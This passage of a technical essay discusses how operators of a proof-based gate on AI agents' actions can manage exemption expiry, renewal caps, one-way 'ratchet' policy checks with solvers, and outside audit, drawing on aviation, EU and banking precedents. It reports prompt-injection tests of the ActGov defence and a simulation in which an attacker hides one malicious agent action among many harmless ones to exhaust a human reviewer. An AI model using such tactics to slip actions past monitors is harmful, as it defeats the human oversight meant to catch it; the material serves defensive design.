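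The first response is mild because the alarm may be false. Existing exemptions continue, but teams that want new ones must wait. The other three responses follow from direct evidence of a fault, so they can be harsher. If every alarm halted the agents, staff would soon start manipulating the figures.

A freeze on exemptions will also shift some work to overrides, so the override rate may rise further just after the alarm. The operator should expect this and review the extra overrides separately, or the freeze will seem to have made matters worse.

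The plan also needs to state who can lift each restriction and on what evidence. For the freeze, the evidence could be a written result from the four checks, signed by someone whose team is not waiting for an exemption. If the checks point to false refusals, the freeze ends once the faulty rule is fixed. If they point to a changed workload, it ends when the new kinds of action have their own baselines.

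Indicators can take up effort that should go into the gate itself. *Safety Performance Indicators*, guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for sites that handle dangerous substances, warns that irrelevant indicators draw attention away from real hazards and lead managers to rely on numbers. It adds that small firms may need very few indicators, if any. An operator with ten refusals a month would learn more by reading all ten than by charting them.

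## Expiry dates on exemptions

An alarm can lead an operator to freeze new exemptions, but the old ones stay in force until somebody closes them, and few people have a reason to. The engineer who asked for an exemption either still uses it or has forgotten it, and a colleague who wants it closed has to show that nothing will break. An exemption can therefore easily go unreviewed for ten years, as many shuttle waivers did. If it has an end date, it closes unless somebody asks to keep it and gives a good enough reason. Lawmakers call such a provision a *sunset clause*.

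The hypothetical exemption for staging volumes runs from 1 March to 31 May. From 1 June, the gate should require a proof for deleting a staging volume, as it does for any other deletion in that tier. This works only if the gate checks the end date every time it evaluates an action. If the date is recorded only in a ticket and someone has to remember to remove the rule, the exemption will probably stay in force after 31 May.

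### How many exemptions stay open

If an operator grants exemptions at a steady pace, the number in force settles at a level that depends heavily on how many of them people renew:

open exemptions = new exemptions per month × length in months / (1 − renewal rate)

Suppose an operator grants 5 exemptions a month, each for 3 months, and renews 80 percent of those that reach their end date. Every exemption runs for one term, 80 percent run for a second, 64 percent for a third, and so on. The average exemption therefore lasts 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 terms, or 15 months. At 5 new exemptions a month, about 75 are open at any time. If the operator renews 20 percent instead, the average exemption lasts 3.75 months and about 19 are open.

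| Renewal rate | Open exemptions | Average life | Exemptions reaching an end date each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 3 months | 5 |
| 20% | 19 | 3.75 months | 6 |
| 50% | 30 | 6 months | 10 |
| 80% | 75 | 15 months | 25 |
| 95% | 300 | 5 years | 100 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Expiry dates therefore don't limit the number of exemptions if renewal is automatic. The number grows by 5 a month indefinitely, as it would without expiry dates, and the operator also has to do the renewal paperwork.

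The number of open exemptions takes a while to settle. At 80 percent renewal, an operator who starts with none has 44 after one year and 62 after two, so growth in the second year doesn't show that approvers have become more lenient.

Shortening the terms of exemptions would probably do little to reduce how many are open. With one-month terms, the formula gives 25 open exemptions instead of 75 only if approvers still turn down one renewal request in five, and they probably wouldn't. If the reasons for exemptions disappear at the same pace as before, an exemption with an 80 percent chance of surviving three months has a 93 percent chance of surviving one. The number of open exemptions then settles at about 70, and approvers face about 70 renewal decisions a month instead of 25. A better guide to the length of a term is the time a team needs to remove the reason for the exemption, by writing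 the missing proof or correcting the rule that caused a false refusal.

### Fixed repair times for aircraft

Airlines use a strict version of expiring exemptions. A broken part would normally ground an aircraft, but each airline may keep a *minimum equipment list* of parts that can be out of order for a limited time under stated conditions. For instance, an aircraft with broken de-icing equipment can fly safely if it stays out of icing conditions. The regulator approves the list, which may be stricter than the master list for that type of aircraft but never looser. Any part related to airworthiness that isn't on the list has to work.

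The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets out the time limits for repairs. An airline must repair a category B fault within 3 days, a category C fault within 10 and a category D fault within 120, counting from the day after somebody records it. Each category A fault has its own limit. Once the limit passes, the aircraft may not fly until the part works.

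An airline may extend the deadline for a category B or C repair once on its own authority, for no longer than the original interval, and should tell the FAA within 24 hours. A category B fault can therefore go unrepaired for six days before the airline must ask the FAA for more time. Any extension for a category A or D repair needs the FAA's agreement. The FAA can withdraw an airline's authority to grant its own extensions if the airline abuses it.

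Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also allows one extension for category D, but is stricter about the reasons. The CAA's *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list* lets an airline extend a repair deadline only when events beyond its control have prevented the repair, and requires a plan to finish the work at the earliest opportunity. Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(f) Minimum equipment list*, the airline should list the names of the people who can authorise extensions, and tell the regulator what the fault was and why nobody repaired it in time.

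These rules work partly because every entry clearly ends when a part is repaired. An exemption from a proof requirement should have an equally clear end, such as "until the world model records where each backup is stored". If nobody can name a repair that would end the exemption, the operator is proposing a permanent change to the tier rules and should treat the decision that way.

An aircraft that flies outside the conditions of its list is legally unairworthy, and an outside regulator can fine the airline. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) proposed a penalty of $263,750 against Southern Airways Express for 29 commercial flights with a malfunctioning autopilot, or about $9,100 a flight. The FAA alleged that required equipment was out of order, a broader charge than missing a repair date.

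A strict expiry date does not help if someone uses the wrong exemption. Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Seeks $7.1 M in Penalties Against American Airlines* (2008) describes an FAA allegation that American used the wrong provisions of its list to return two aircraft to service in December 2007, then flew them 58 times in violation of the rules. An FAA inspector found the first improper deferral. The proposed fine also covered other matters, including drug testing. The equivalent at a gate would be deleting a production volume under an exemption meant for staging volumes. The gate's check would show a valid exemption well within its dates.

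Regulators can be lax too. AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices* reports that government auditors found improper deferrals at the largest US regional airline and concluded that the FAA had not done enough about the risks. The FAA also found it hard to end a temporary measure of its own. According to the FAA's *N 8900.625*, the agency issued an interim deviation in April 2018 from its policy on equipment that airlines had added to aircraft without an evaluation for the list, and kept it in effect until November 2019 through successive extensions.

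### Exemptions that last while a request is pending

The European Union's RoHS directive restricts hazardous substances such as lead in electrical and electronic equipment, but exempts particular uses until set dates. An exemption ends on its set date if nobody applies to renew it, according to *Factsheet exemption processes in RoHS and ELV* (2024), a guide from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's trade association. If somebody does apply, the RoHS directive itself, *Directive 2011/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), keeps the exemption valid until the European Commission decides. If the Commission refuses the renewal, the exemption lasts another 12 to 18 months.

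The European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure* requires manufacturers to apply at least 18 months before the end date and gives a decision time of 18 to 24 months. A manufacturer who applies on the last permitted day can expect an answer between the end date and six months after it. If the Commission refuses, the exemption lasts one to two years past its original end date. The directive requires the Commission to decide six months before the end date unless specific circumstances justify another deadline, but at its stated pace the Commission cannot do this for anyone who applies that late.

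One exemption that went through this process, 7(a), covers lead in solders with a high melting point. A study for the European Commission ran from October 2020 to February 2022, but the Commission's text renewing the exemption dates from 2025.

Letting exemptions continue during a review gives manufacturers time to redesign products and protects firms that applied on time from losing their exemptions because officials were slow. But it also gives every holder a reason to apply, however weak the case, because the holder keeps the exemption until officials decide, so the expiry date mainly ends exemptions that nobody wants any more.

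A gate can protect applicants from a slow reviewer with less downside. If a team applies on time and the reviewer hasn't answered, the gate could extend the exemption once, for one week, and then let it expire. The record should show that the reviewer caused the delay, so the operator can see whether the review needs more people.

### Programmes funded after their authorisation has lapsed

Many US laws state how much money Congress envisions for a federal programme and for how long. The rules of both houses can block spending without a current authorisation of this kind, but members have often waived those rules.

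The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides Congress with budget analysis, counts the results. In the CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), it identified 1,447 authorisations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began, and linked 512 of them to $494 billion of funding for that year. Comparable counts come from the CBO (2023) and the CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*:

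| Fiscal year | Expired authorisations | Those linked to funding | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,108 | 428 | $510 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The number of lapsed authorisations rose by 31 percent in three years, while the funding hardly changed. The CBO warns that these comparisons show only broad trends because its analysts must use judgment to match funding to laws.

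In the 2024 count, 49 percent of the expired authorisations had lapsed at least a decade earlier, and the oldest dated from 1980. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) gives the example of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which still received funding in 2025 under an authorisation that ran out in 1996.

A lapsed authorisation doesn't make a programme illegal. A separate law often creates the programme, and the CBO describes the authorisation as guidance about funding. Congress may also have good reasons to keep funding programmes it has not yet reauthorised. But the expiry date has failed to force a review in these cases, because Congress, which is supposed to observe the date, can keep funding the programmes after it passes.

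RealClearInvestigations complains that the money for these programmes sits inside spending packages thousands of pages long, so nobody votes on whether to keep funding each one. An operator can make the same mistake by letting an approver renew 25 exemptions with one click. Each renewal should be a separate decision, and the gate should stop applying an exemption on its end date even if nobody has decided whether to renew it.

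### Making renewal a real decision

Expiry dates at a gate are most likely to fail because renewal becomes routine. At a renewal rate of 80 percent, the approvers in the example face 25 requests a month, most of which resemble ones they have already granted. People who answer many similar questions tend to stop examining them, as Anthropic's test with a planted command suggested. If the exemptions cover harmless actions, the operator should correct the rule that blocks those actions instead of renewing the exemptions.

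One remedy is to require a renewal request to include evidence that did not exist when the exemption began. The request could list everything the exemption now covers, how many actions ran under it, and what the verifier found when the operator replayed them. It should also explain why the promised repair is unfinished, as British airlines must. An approver can then reject a request that merely repeats the original reason, without showing that the exemption is dangerous.

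The approver should also change with each renewal. Under the airline rules, the operator can grant itself the first extension, but any further extension needs the regulator's approval. A gate could let a safety engineer outside the team approve the first renewal and require a more senior person who is accountable for losses to approve any later ones. In a company with only a few engineers, the second approver may have to be the chief executive, which is inconvenient but will keep requests rare.

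A cap on renewals limits the number of open exemptions even if approvers still grant 80 percent of requests. With at most one renewal, the example settles at 27 open exemptions instead of 75, because each exemption lasts 3 months plus an 80 percent chance of 3 more. Shorter renewals also help. If the first term lasts 3 months and each renewal lasts one month, with no cap and 80 percent still renewed each time, the number is 35. Allowing only a single one-month renewal gives 19, the same as cutting the renewal rate to 20 percent. These figures again assume that approvers don't grant more requests because the terms are shorter. But with a single one-month renewal, only 20 exemptions would be open even if approvers granted every renewal.

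The obvious way to get around a cap is to let an exemption lapse and apply for a new one with the same scope. The FAA faces a similar problem with scheduled maintenance, which some aircraft operators may postpone by up to 10 percent of the interval, but never by more than 500 hours. The FAA's *N 8900.541* requires a technical reason for each postponement, which excludes flight schedules and marketing. It also forbids repeated postponements that add up to a longer interval for the whole fleet. A gate's operator can apply the same idea by comparing the actions a new exemption would cover with those covered by exemptions that ended in the past year. If they overlap, the request should count as a renewal.

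A team may also get around an expiry date by overriding every refusal after its exemption ends, which in effect continues the exemption with no end date. Operators could limit overrides for the same kind of action, for example to five a month, and require a team that needs more to apply for an exemption, which would be subject to the renewal rules. Some operators may also want to limit the total number of exemptions.

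### When an expiry stops something important

If the exemption for staging volumes expires and nobody notices, the nightly script can no longer delete old volumes. The storage fills up, and by morning every test has stopped. An engineer then grants an emergency exemption, probably with less thought than an ordinary renewal would have received.

US government funding, unlike an authorisation, has an end date that stops work. According to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States federal budget*, funding expired after midnight on 1 October 2025 and the resulting shutdown lasted until 12 November. Congress ended it with a stopgap law that extended funding only to 30 January 2026. The deadline did force a decision, but only a temporary one, after six weeks of disruption.

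A *safe fallback* makes it less disruptive when an exemption lapses at a gate. When the exemption for staging volumes ends, the script could detach old volumes and keep them for 30 days instead of deleting them. Detaching is reversible, so it needs no proof, and the main drawback is some extra storage. Airlines use similar restrictions. In one FAA example, an aircraft with broken distance-measuring equipment may still fly if it stays below about 24,000 feet.

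Some actions, such as an urgent payment to a supplier, have no harmless substitute. For those, the fallback can be to have a person approve each action, with each approval recorded as an override. This is weaker than a proof, but it keeps the service running and makes somebody deal with the lapsed exemption every time a payment is due. The operator should agree on the fallback when granting the exemption, because an engineer can't be expected to design one during an emergency such as a full disk.

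The operator should also test the fallback before the exemption expires. Two weeks before the end date, the gate could ignore the exemption for an hour on a working afternoon. If nothing fails, the team may not need a renewal. If something does, the people who depend on the exemption are at work to respond, and they have two weeks to write a proof or make a case for more time.

Deadlines can also fall at the same time. Many RoHS exemptions shared an end date of 21 July 2016, and GreenSoft Technology's *Renewal requests submitted for large number of EU RoHS 2 exemptions* reports that the Commission received many renewal applications between October 2014 and January 2015. Airlines largely avoid this problem because each repair interval begins when somebody finds a fault, and faults occur on different days.

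A gate's operator is most likely to give many exemptions the same end date when introducing the policy. If 75 existing exemptions all receive three months on the same day, they will end together, and reviewing them at 20 minutes each will take 25 hours. Spreading the end dates over those 13 weeks reduces the work to about six reviews, or two hours, a week. The exemptions that cover production data or allow the most actions should expire first. Moving a date later to even out the work should count as a renewal, or staggering will become a way to avoid the cap.

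### Exemptions that report when they are no longer needed

An end date is a guess about how long a team will need an exemption. Software can sometimes detect when the need ends, as the programming language Rust already does for compiler warnings. A compiler translates a program into a form a computer can run, and warns about suspicious code, such as an unused variable. A programmer who thinks a warning is mistaken can switch it off with the marker `allow`, which stays in the code until somebody removes it.

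The marker `expect` also hides the warning, but the compiler raises a new one if the original problem does not occur. In the example in Rust's *UNFULFILLED_LINT_EXPECTATIONS*, a programmer marks a variable as unused, but the next line prints it. The compiler reports that the expectation is unfulfilled, and the programmer can delete the marker. xFrednet (2024), a Rust contributor, submitted the change that made `expect` a stable part of the language.

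At a proof gate, the equivalent would work in the background. The gate would let an exempted action run immediately, then use the verifier to check whether a proof was available, based on the state recorded when the action ran. If the verifier accepted a proof for every such action over 30 days, the gate would report that the exemption is unneeded and bring its end date forward to the following week. This would replace the occasional replay of exempted actions with a continuous check.

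Self-reporting exemptions should work best for false refusals. In *Don't allow, expect! (and be reasonable)*, a discussion on Rust's user forum, one programmer describes reporting mistaken warnings to the checker's maintainers, then using `expect` to suppress them. Once the maintainers fix the mistake, the compiler points out the leftover marker. A team that reports a faulty rule in the gate could likewise use a self-reporting exemption until the rule is fixed.

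Broad exemptions weaken the method. The Rust manual explains that an expectation about a whole group of warnings is fulfilled if any one of them occurs. Similarly, an exemption for 312 volumes would still appear necessary if the verifier failed to find a proof for just one. The gate should therefore report the result for each volume, so the operator can keep the exemption for that volume and close it for the other 311.

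Some exemptions look unnecessary only because they haven't been needed yet. Forum users note that a warning may appear in one version of the compiler and not in another, so a programmer who supports both cannot rely on `expect`. An exemption for disaster recovery might likewise go unused for eleven months and then be essential. The operator could rehearse the recovery in a test environment to see whether the verifier now finds a proof. One user suggests switching every `allow` to `expect` for a while when dropping support for old compiler versions, to find markers that can be removed. Similarly, an operator could replay all open exemptions after each verifier upgrade to find those that are no longer needed.

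The gate should count only proofs that the agent could have supplied within the request's time limit. If a live request lapses after a minute, a proof that takes an hour of overnight searching to find would come too late, even if the verifier accepts it. Slower proofs still show that the exempted action was safe under the model, and they may persuade the team to allow a longer wait.

An exemption can also look unneeded because somebody has added a false assumption to the world model. The exemption then closes and proof coverage rises, but the data are no safer. The operator should therefore repeat the check with the world model from the reference date, as in the occasional replay. If the proof works only with the newer model, a named person should confirm the new assumption before the exemption closes.

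This method also won't find the most dangerous exemptions. If an exempted action violates the specification, a sound verifier will never accept a proof for it, so the exemption will still seem necessary until it expires.

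## Thresholds that can be tightened but not quietly loosened

If an exemption expires on schedule but its replacement covers more, the gate ends up looser than before. A *ratchet* is a rule that lets people tighten a limit by the ordinary procedure but requires a harder one, such as a decision by someone outside the team, to loosen it. This suits a gate because false refusals and delays mostly push people towards loosening it.

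### Three limits that move one way

The simplest ratchet applies to a number. If a tier caps the probability of permanent data loss at one in a million, an engineer could use an ordinary ticket to tighten the cap to one in two million, but not to loosen it to one in 500,000.

A second kind is a ceiling on open exemptions that falls whenever the count falls:

new ceiling = the smaller of the old ceiling and the number of exemptions open at the end of the month

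An operator who has 75 open exemptions and closes 10 may never again have more than 65. During a month, a team can still close one exemption and open another. If the operator lowered the ceiling every time an exemption closed, the ceiling would always equal the number of open exemptions, and nobody could open a new one.

Even a monthly ceiling can fall too fast. In the earlier example with an average of 75 open exemptions, the count would typically vary by about 9 (√75 ≈ 8.7) if exemptions began at random times. One quiet month could therefore set a limit too low for normal work. A gentler version lowers the ceiling once a quarter, to that quarter's highest month-end count. A ceiling on the count also treats broad and narrow exemptions alike, so it is better to cap a measure of permissiveness.

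The third kind applies to the policy itself. Agents may take an action without a proof tomorrow only if they can already take it without a proof today. This rule does not depend on the number of exemptions, so merging a hundred narrow exemptions into one broad one does not get around it.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

Write old(a, s) if today's rules let action a run without a proof in state s, and new(a, s) if tomorrow's rules do. The ratchet requires:

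for every a and s, if new(a, s) then old(a, s)

There are far too many actions and states to test one at a time, so an SMT solver looks for a violation instead. It searches for values of a and s that make this true:

new(a, s) and not old(a, s)

If the solver proves that no such values exist, the new version passes. If it finds some, they are a counterexample describing a specific action that would no longer require a proof under the new version.

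In an invented example, one rule grants an exemption for deleting storage volumes and another restricts it:

| | Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: no proof needed if the name begins with | "staging-" | "staging-eu-" |
| Rule 2: proof needed anyway if the volume | holds customer data, or is attached to a running machine | holds customer data |

The change might cut the number of exempt volumes from 312 to 90 and still loosen the rule, because it drops the condition that a volume not be attached to a running machine. The solver checks for loosening by looking for a volume that is exempt under the new rule but not the current one. Every name that begins with "staging-eu-" also begins with "staging-", and both versions exclude customer data, so only the dropped condition can produce such a volume. The solver returns something like "staging-eu-7", which holds no customer data but is attached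 to a running machine. If the engineer restores the condition, the search finds nothing and the change passes.

Tools for this comparison already exist for Cedar, the policy language used by Amazon's gate for agents. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source program that classifies a new set of policies as equivalent to the old one, less permissive, more permissive or incomparable. "Incomparable" means each version allows something the other does not, as in the example above. A ratchet must reject incomparable versions as well as more permissive ones.

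*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that five analyses of Cedar policies never miss a violation and never report a false one, provided that the solver is correct. One of these analyses checks whether one set of policies allows everything that another allows. If a gate accepts an edit only when the old policies allow everything the new ones allow, edits can tighten the policies but not loosen them. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, so the check could be fast enough to run on every proposed edit.

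Amazon offers a similar check for IAM, the system that controls what users and programs may do in its cloud. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which an existing policy lets people start and stop virtual machines tagged with their own name. The new version omits the tag condition, and the check returns FAIL. Torlak notes that Zelkova, Amazon's program for analysing IAM policies, can report problems that do not exist but does not miss real ones. In a ratchet, a false alarm causes an unnecessary review but does not let a loosening through.

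A check works as a ratchet only if people cannot skip it. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes the comparison as an optional step for someone editing a policy, with a charge for each use. The comparison is more reliable as part of automated deployment, as in an AWS example where deployment goes ahead only if the check succeeds.

That example compares each new policy with a fixed reference policy, whereas the ratchet formula compares it with the previous version. If every version passes the comparison with the previous one, the hundredth still requires proof wherever the first did. But once somebody approves a loosening, the next comparison starts from the looser version, so the check never shows the combined effect of ten small approved loosenings. Comparing with a fixed reference shows the combined effect, but lets a team undo any tightening made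 since the reference date. An operator can run both checks, using the reference classification as the fixed version.

Neither comparison covers changes to the data that the rules depend on. In Torlak's running example, a course's category on an online learning platform helps decide who may take it, so moving the course to another category changes access without any edit to the policy. At a gate, somebody could remove the "customer data" label from a production volume, and the solver would still find the old and new rules equivalent. The labels and groups that exemptions rely on therefore need their own restrictions on who may change them.

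### Policies proposed by a language model

Writing rules by hand for hundreds of tools is slow, so *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives much of the work to a language model. The model reads tool descriptions and records of harmless tasks and successful attacks, then proposes rules. The Z3 solver searches for any case in which the rules would break a security assertion from a list written beforehand. An assertion might state that text from an untrusted web page can never cause an agent to send a message. If Z3 finds such a case, the model revises the rules. Once Z3 finds none, an administrator reviews the rules, and the system freezes them before agents start work.

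Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents handle changing tasks that contain hidden instructions meant to misdirect them. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 3.6 to 11.1 percent of runs, depending on the model. With ActGov, they succeeded in at most 0.7 percent. On unattacked tasks, ActGov left one model's completion rate unchanged at 66.7 percent but lowered another's from 76.7 to 60.0 percent. The tests used a fixed policy, so they do not show whether the policy would stay strict over a year of revisions.

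The formal check rejects any set of rules that breaks an assertion, however the model came to propose it. It still allows rules to be loosened, because Z3 compares the new rules with the assertions, not with the old rules. If no assertion mentioned storage volumes, the model could propose letting agents delete every volume, Z3 would find no violation, and only the administrator could block the change. Some loosening is intended, since the records of harmless tasks are used to find rules that are too strict.

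Under the model's prompts, evidence from attacks may remove permissions but must never grant new ones, and each round of revision has a limit on new and changed rules. But the model can disregard these instructions, and Z3 would catch this only if the result broke an assertion.

According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier system, Progent, uses a solver to determine whether each policy update narrows or widens what an agent may do. An operator could use assertions for things that must never happen and also compare each update with the old rules to detect loosening. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests approving policies automatically when they meet the customer's standards and inspecting the rest more closely. If a gate worked this way, the administrator would save time by reading only the changes that widen permissions.

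### Moving actions between tiers

A ratchet on exemptions does little good if a team can move an action to a tier that needs no proof. MISRA (2020), which publishes rules for writing critical software in the languages C and C++, restricts this kind of move. A programmer may never break a Mandatory guideline, and may break a Required one only with an approved, documented deviation. Advisory guidelines are recommendations. At the start of a project, the customer and the supplier agree on a plan that can change these categories, but only as follows:

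| Published category | May become |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | No other category |
| Required | Mandatory |
| Advisory | Required, Mandatory or Disapplied (ignored altogether) |

MISRA encourages moving guidelines to Mandatory because only a few Required guidelines ever present a compelling case for a deviation. A project can therefore make many Required guidelines Mandatory and limit the spread of violations.

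Under a similar rule at a gate, deleting a production volume would always stay in the irreversible tier. If a company started taking nightly snapshots, it would have to keep the deletion in that tier, update the world model, and let the agent prove that a copy survives, rather than rely on someone's belief that the snapshots are safe.

The Mandatory category also allows no deviations. This prevents anyone from doing what NASA did when it moved Challenger's O-rings to a stricter category and then waived that category's main requirement.

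MISRA's scheme is closer to a fixed minimum than a ratchet, because each project starts from the published categories. If one project raises a guideline from Required to Mandatory, the next can leave it at Required. MISRA also allows a less stringent plan for *adopted code*, meaning code from outside the current project, though nobody may relax a guideline published as Mandatory. Adopted code includes code from earlier versions of the same project, so a team can keep the looser plan by keeping its old code. MISRA requires a review of every violation in adopted code, which limits the damage but adds to the reviewers' work. A gate with easier rules for older agents would create the same incentive to keep those agents running.

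### The same limit with a new calculation

A ratchet on a number cannot stop somebody from changing how the number is calculated. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed how it calculated *value at risk*, a figure on which it had set limits. Value at risk estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in all but the worst few percent of cases.

The U.S. Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. In January 2012 this portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits for four days. Analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and the office hurriedly replaced it while still over the limit. The case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale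 C* dates the switch to 30 January.

The new model immediately halved the portfolio's value at risk. The breach ended without anyone selling a position or raising the limit, and the traders had room to take more risk. Over the quarter they increased the portfolio's net face value from $51 billion to $157 billion. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank later found that the new model depended on error-prone manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and went back to the old model on 10 May.

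The switch was only part of the failure. The portfolio also broke the office's other limits, and the U.S. Senate counted more than 330 breaches of limits and advisories in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly ignored these breaches or raised the limit. In February another measure showed a possible $6.3 billion loss over a year, and staff dismissed it as "garbage". The old value-at-risk model might not have stopped the traders either. But a raised limit is easier to notice than a changed model, because changing the model leaves the limit's number the same.

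Replacing the model that estimates risk could loosen a gate without changing its threshold. Suppose a gate allows a deletion only if the probability of data loss is at most one in a million. Two backups share a storage system, and the current model estimates a one in 30,000 chance of losing both, because a single fault could destroy them together. The gate blocks the deletion. A new model treats the backups as independent, gives each a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and multiplies the two to get one in a million, so the deletion passes. ActGov is exposed to a similar problem. Its fixed rules rely partly on facts that a language model extracts, such as whether an address came from the user or an untrusted page, so replacing that model could change which actions pass.

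The rule against quiet loosening has to cover both the limit and the calculation whose result is compared with it. Before switching models, the operator can run the past quarter's proposed actions through the old and new models and treat every action that passes only under the new one as a loosening.

For a gate that uses formal proofs, the operator can also compare the definitions directly. Every outcome that was possible in the old world model should remain possible in the new one, and the old specification should accept every state that the new one accepts. A company that really has moved its backups to separate storage will fail the first test, because its new model rules out losing them along with the volume. It should fail, because somebody should check that the backups have moved before the gate relies on it.

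### What ratchets can make worse

A ratchet locks in mistaken limits as well as sound ones. In AWS's account of the Cedar tool, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing application into three, expecting them to mean the same as the original. Comparing the two versions shows that the new one is stricter, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. A ratchet would have allowed this change and then blocked the fix, because restoring owners' access counts as granting new access. It would also have prevented the loosening of the airline gate that Reddy and colleagues found to be wrong about nineteen times in twenty.

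Strict rules can also stop fitting the work. Zhang and colleagues took rules that ActGov had developed for one benchmark and applied them to the tasks in AgentDyn. No attack succeeded, but agents completed only 10 percent of unattacked tasks, compared with 60 percent under rules developed for AgentDyn. A company whose agents take on new work could have the same problem, and a ratchet would prevent it from adjusting the rules. Staff would then probably rely on overrides, so more unproved actions could pass the gate than under a looser rule that fitted the work.

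A ratchet can also discourage people from tightening anything. A team that has 65 exemptions and a ceiling of 65 has a reason to keep one it no longer needs, since closing it may permanently lower the ceiling to 64. An engineer who suspects that a threshold could be stricter may leave it alone for the same reason. One remedy is to run a stricter rule in the background for 30 days and record what it would have refused. Another is to enforce it for a fixed trial period, after which the old rule returns unless somebody confirms the new one. The ratchet would apply only after confirmation.

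The most serious safety objection to tightening is that it can overload the people who review refused actions. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled each one safe, needing approval or forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

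This reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent:

chance of catching a dangerous action = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore perfect for the first 25 reviews and misses four dangerous actions in five from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that should go to the reviewer:

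| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything for review was worse in each case, because routine actions took attention away from dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time under a strict policy that sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, but it did not succeed under a policy that sent 26 percent until there were about 100 harmless actions.

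Turan states that no human reviewers took part and that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The formula also has no term for rest, so it does not account for breaks or handovers to a colleague. Anthropic's test with a planted command hints at the same effect in people but does not establish it. The simulation gives a reason to worry about reviewers' workload, but its percentages should not be used to set a threshold.

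A proof gate keeps a refused action blocked unless somebody overrides the refusal, whereas in Turan's simulation an action that nobody reviews runs automatically. An operator can therefore tighten the threshold and still limit each person to a manageable number of override requests a day. The remaining actions wait instead of running unreviewed, but the delay creates its own pressure for exemptions. If a stricter threshold would raise refusals from 120 to 400 a month, the operator should first work out who will write proofs for the additional 280 actions, or which of them can wait.

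### A slow and public way to loosen

The usual answer to lock-in is to allow loosening, but make it slow, public and subject to someone else's decision. A team that wants to loosen a gate's rule could publish the solver's counterexamples, which show what actions would no longer need a proof, and its evidence that those actions are safe. After a two-week wait, someone with no stake in the team's deadlines would decide. If a single action is urgent, the team can ask for an override in the meantime.

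The waiting period means that loosening a rule isn't the quickest way to meet tomorrow's deadline. Publication lets the people who bear the risk object, as AWS customers did in December 2021 after a bot publicly posted an edit that let support systems read their files. An outside decision-maker matters most when the team and its managers all want the same answer.

JPMorgan hurried its switch to the new model and did not get the approval it should have had from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The regulator received routine notices that the model would sharply reduce the measured risk but did not ask why. Notifying an outsider of a change is therefore a much weaker safeguard than requiring the outsider's consent.

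Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause is a harder test, because the company changed the rule openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped the policy's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

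The change was public, and anyone could compare the two versions. But the policy was voluntary, so Anthropic could revise it without the consent of the people a pause was meant to protect, and a longer internal review would not have changed that. Anthropic went ahead even though making the change publicly hurt its reputation.

The revision was deliberate, not drift, and it may have been right. If one developer pauses while less careful competitors continue, the pause might do little for safety. An irrevocable pledge would have bound Anthropic even then. An outside body with the power to decide could have weighed this argument against the company's commercial interest in continuing, which Anthropic was poorly placed to do alone.

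An operator that controls both the gate and its release procedure is in a similar position. It can shorten the two-week wait to an hour and then loosen the threshold under the new procedure. Changes to the release procedure should therefore have to go through the existing procedure. A tamper-evident log can prove that somebody skipped this step, but preventing it requires making the change depend on the agreement of someone outside the operator. MISRA's arrangement does this on a small scale. The plan is an agreement between supplier and customer, so a supplier that wants looser rules has to persuade the customer to accept them.

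## Outside audit of exceptions

An operator that reviews its own exceptions can pick a lenient reviewer, leave awkward cases off the list or ignore a bad result. An outside audit removes those options. The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted independent engineers to decide on waivers themselves. An auditor instead examines exceptions already granted, so the operator still makes the decisions, but an outsider measures how many were wrong.

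### From a list of exceptions to a rate

The auditor first asks for a list of every exemption in force during the period, every action that ran under one, every override and every tier change. The list should also include the actions that ran without a proof because of a tier change, which the operator can find using the reference classification. In month 12 of the earlier worked example, the list would contain 820 actions.

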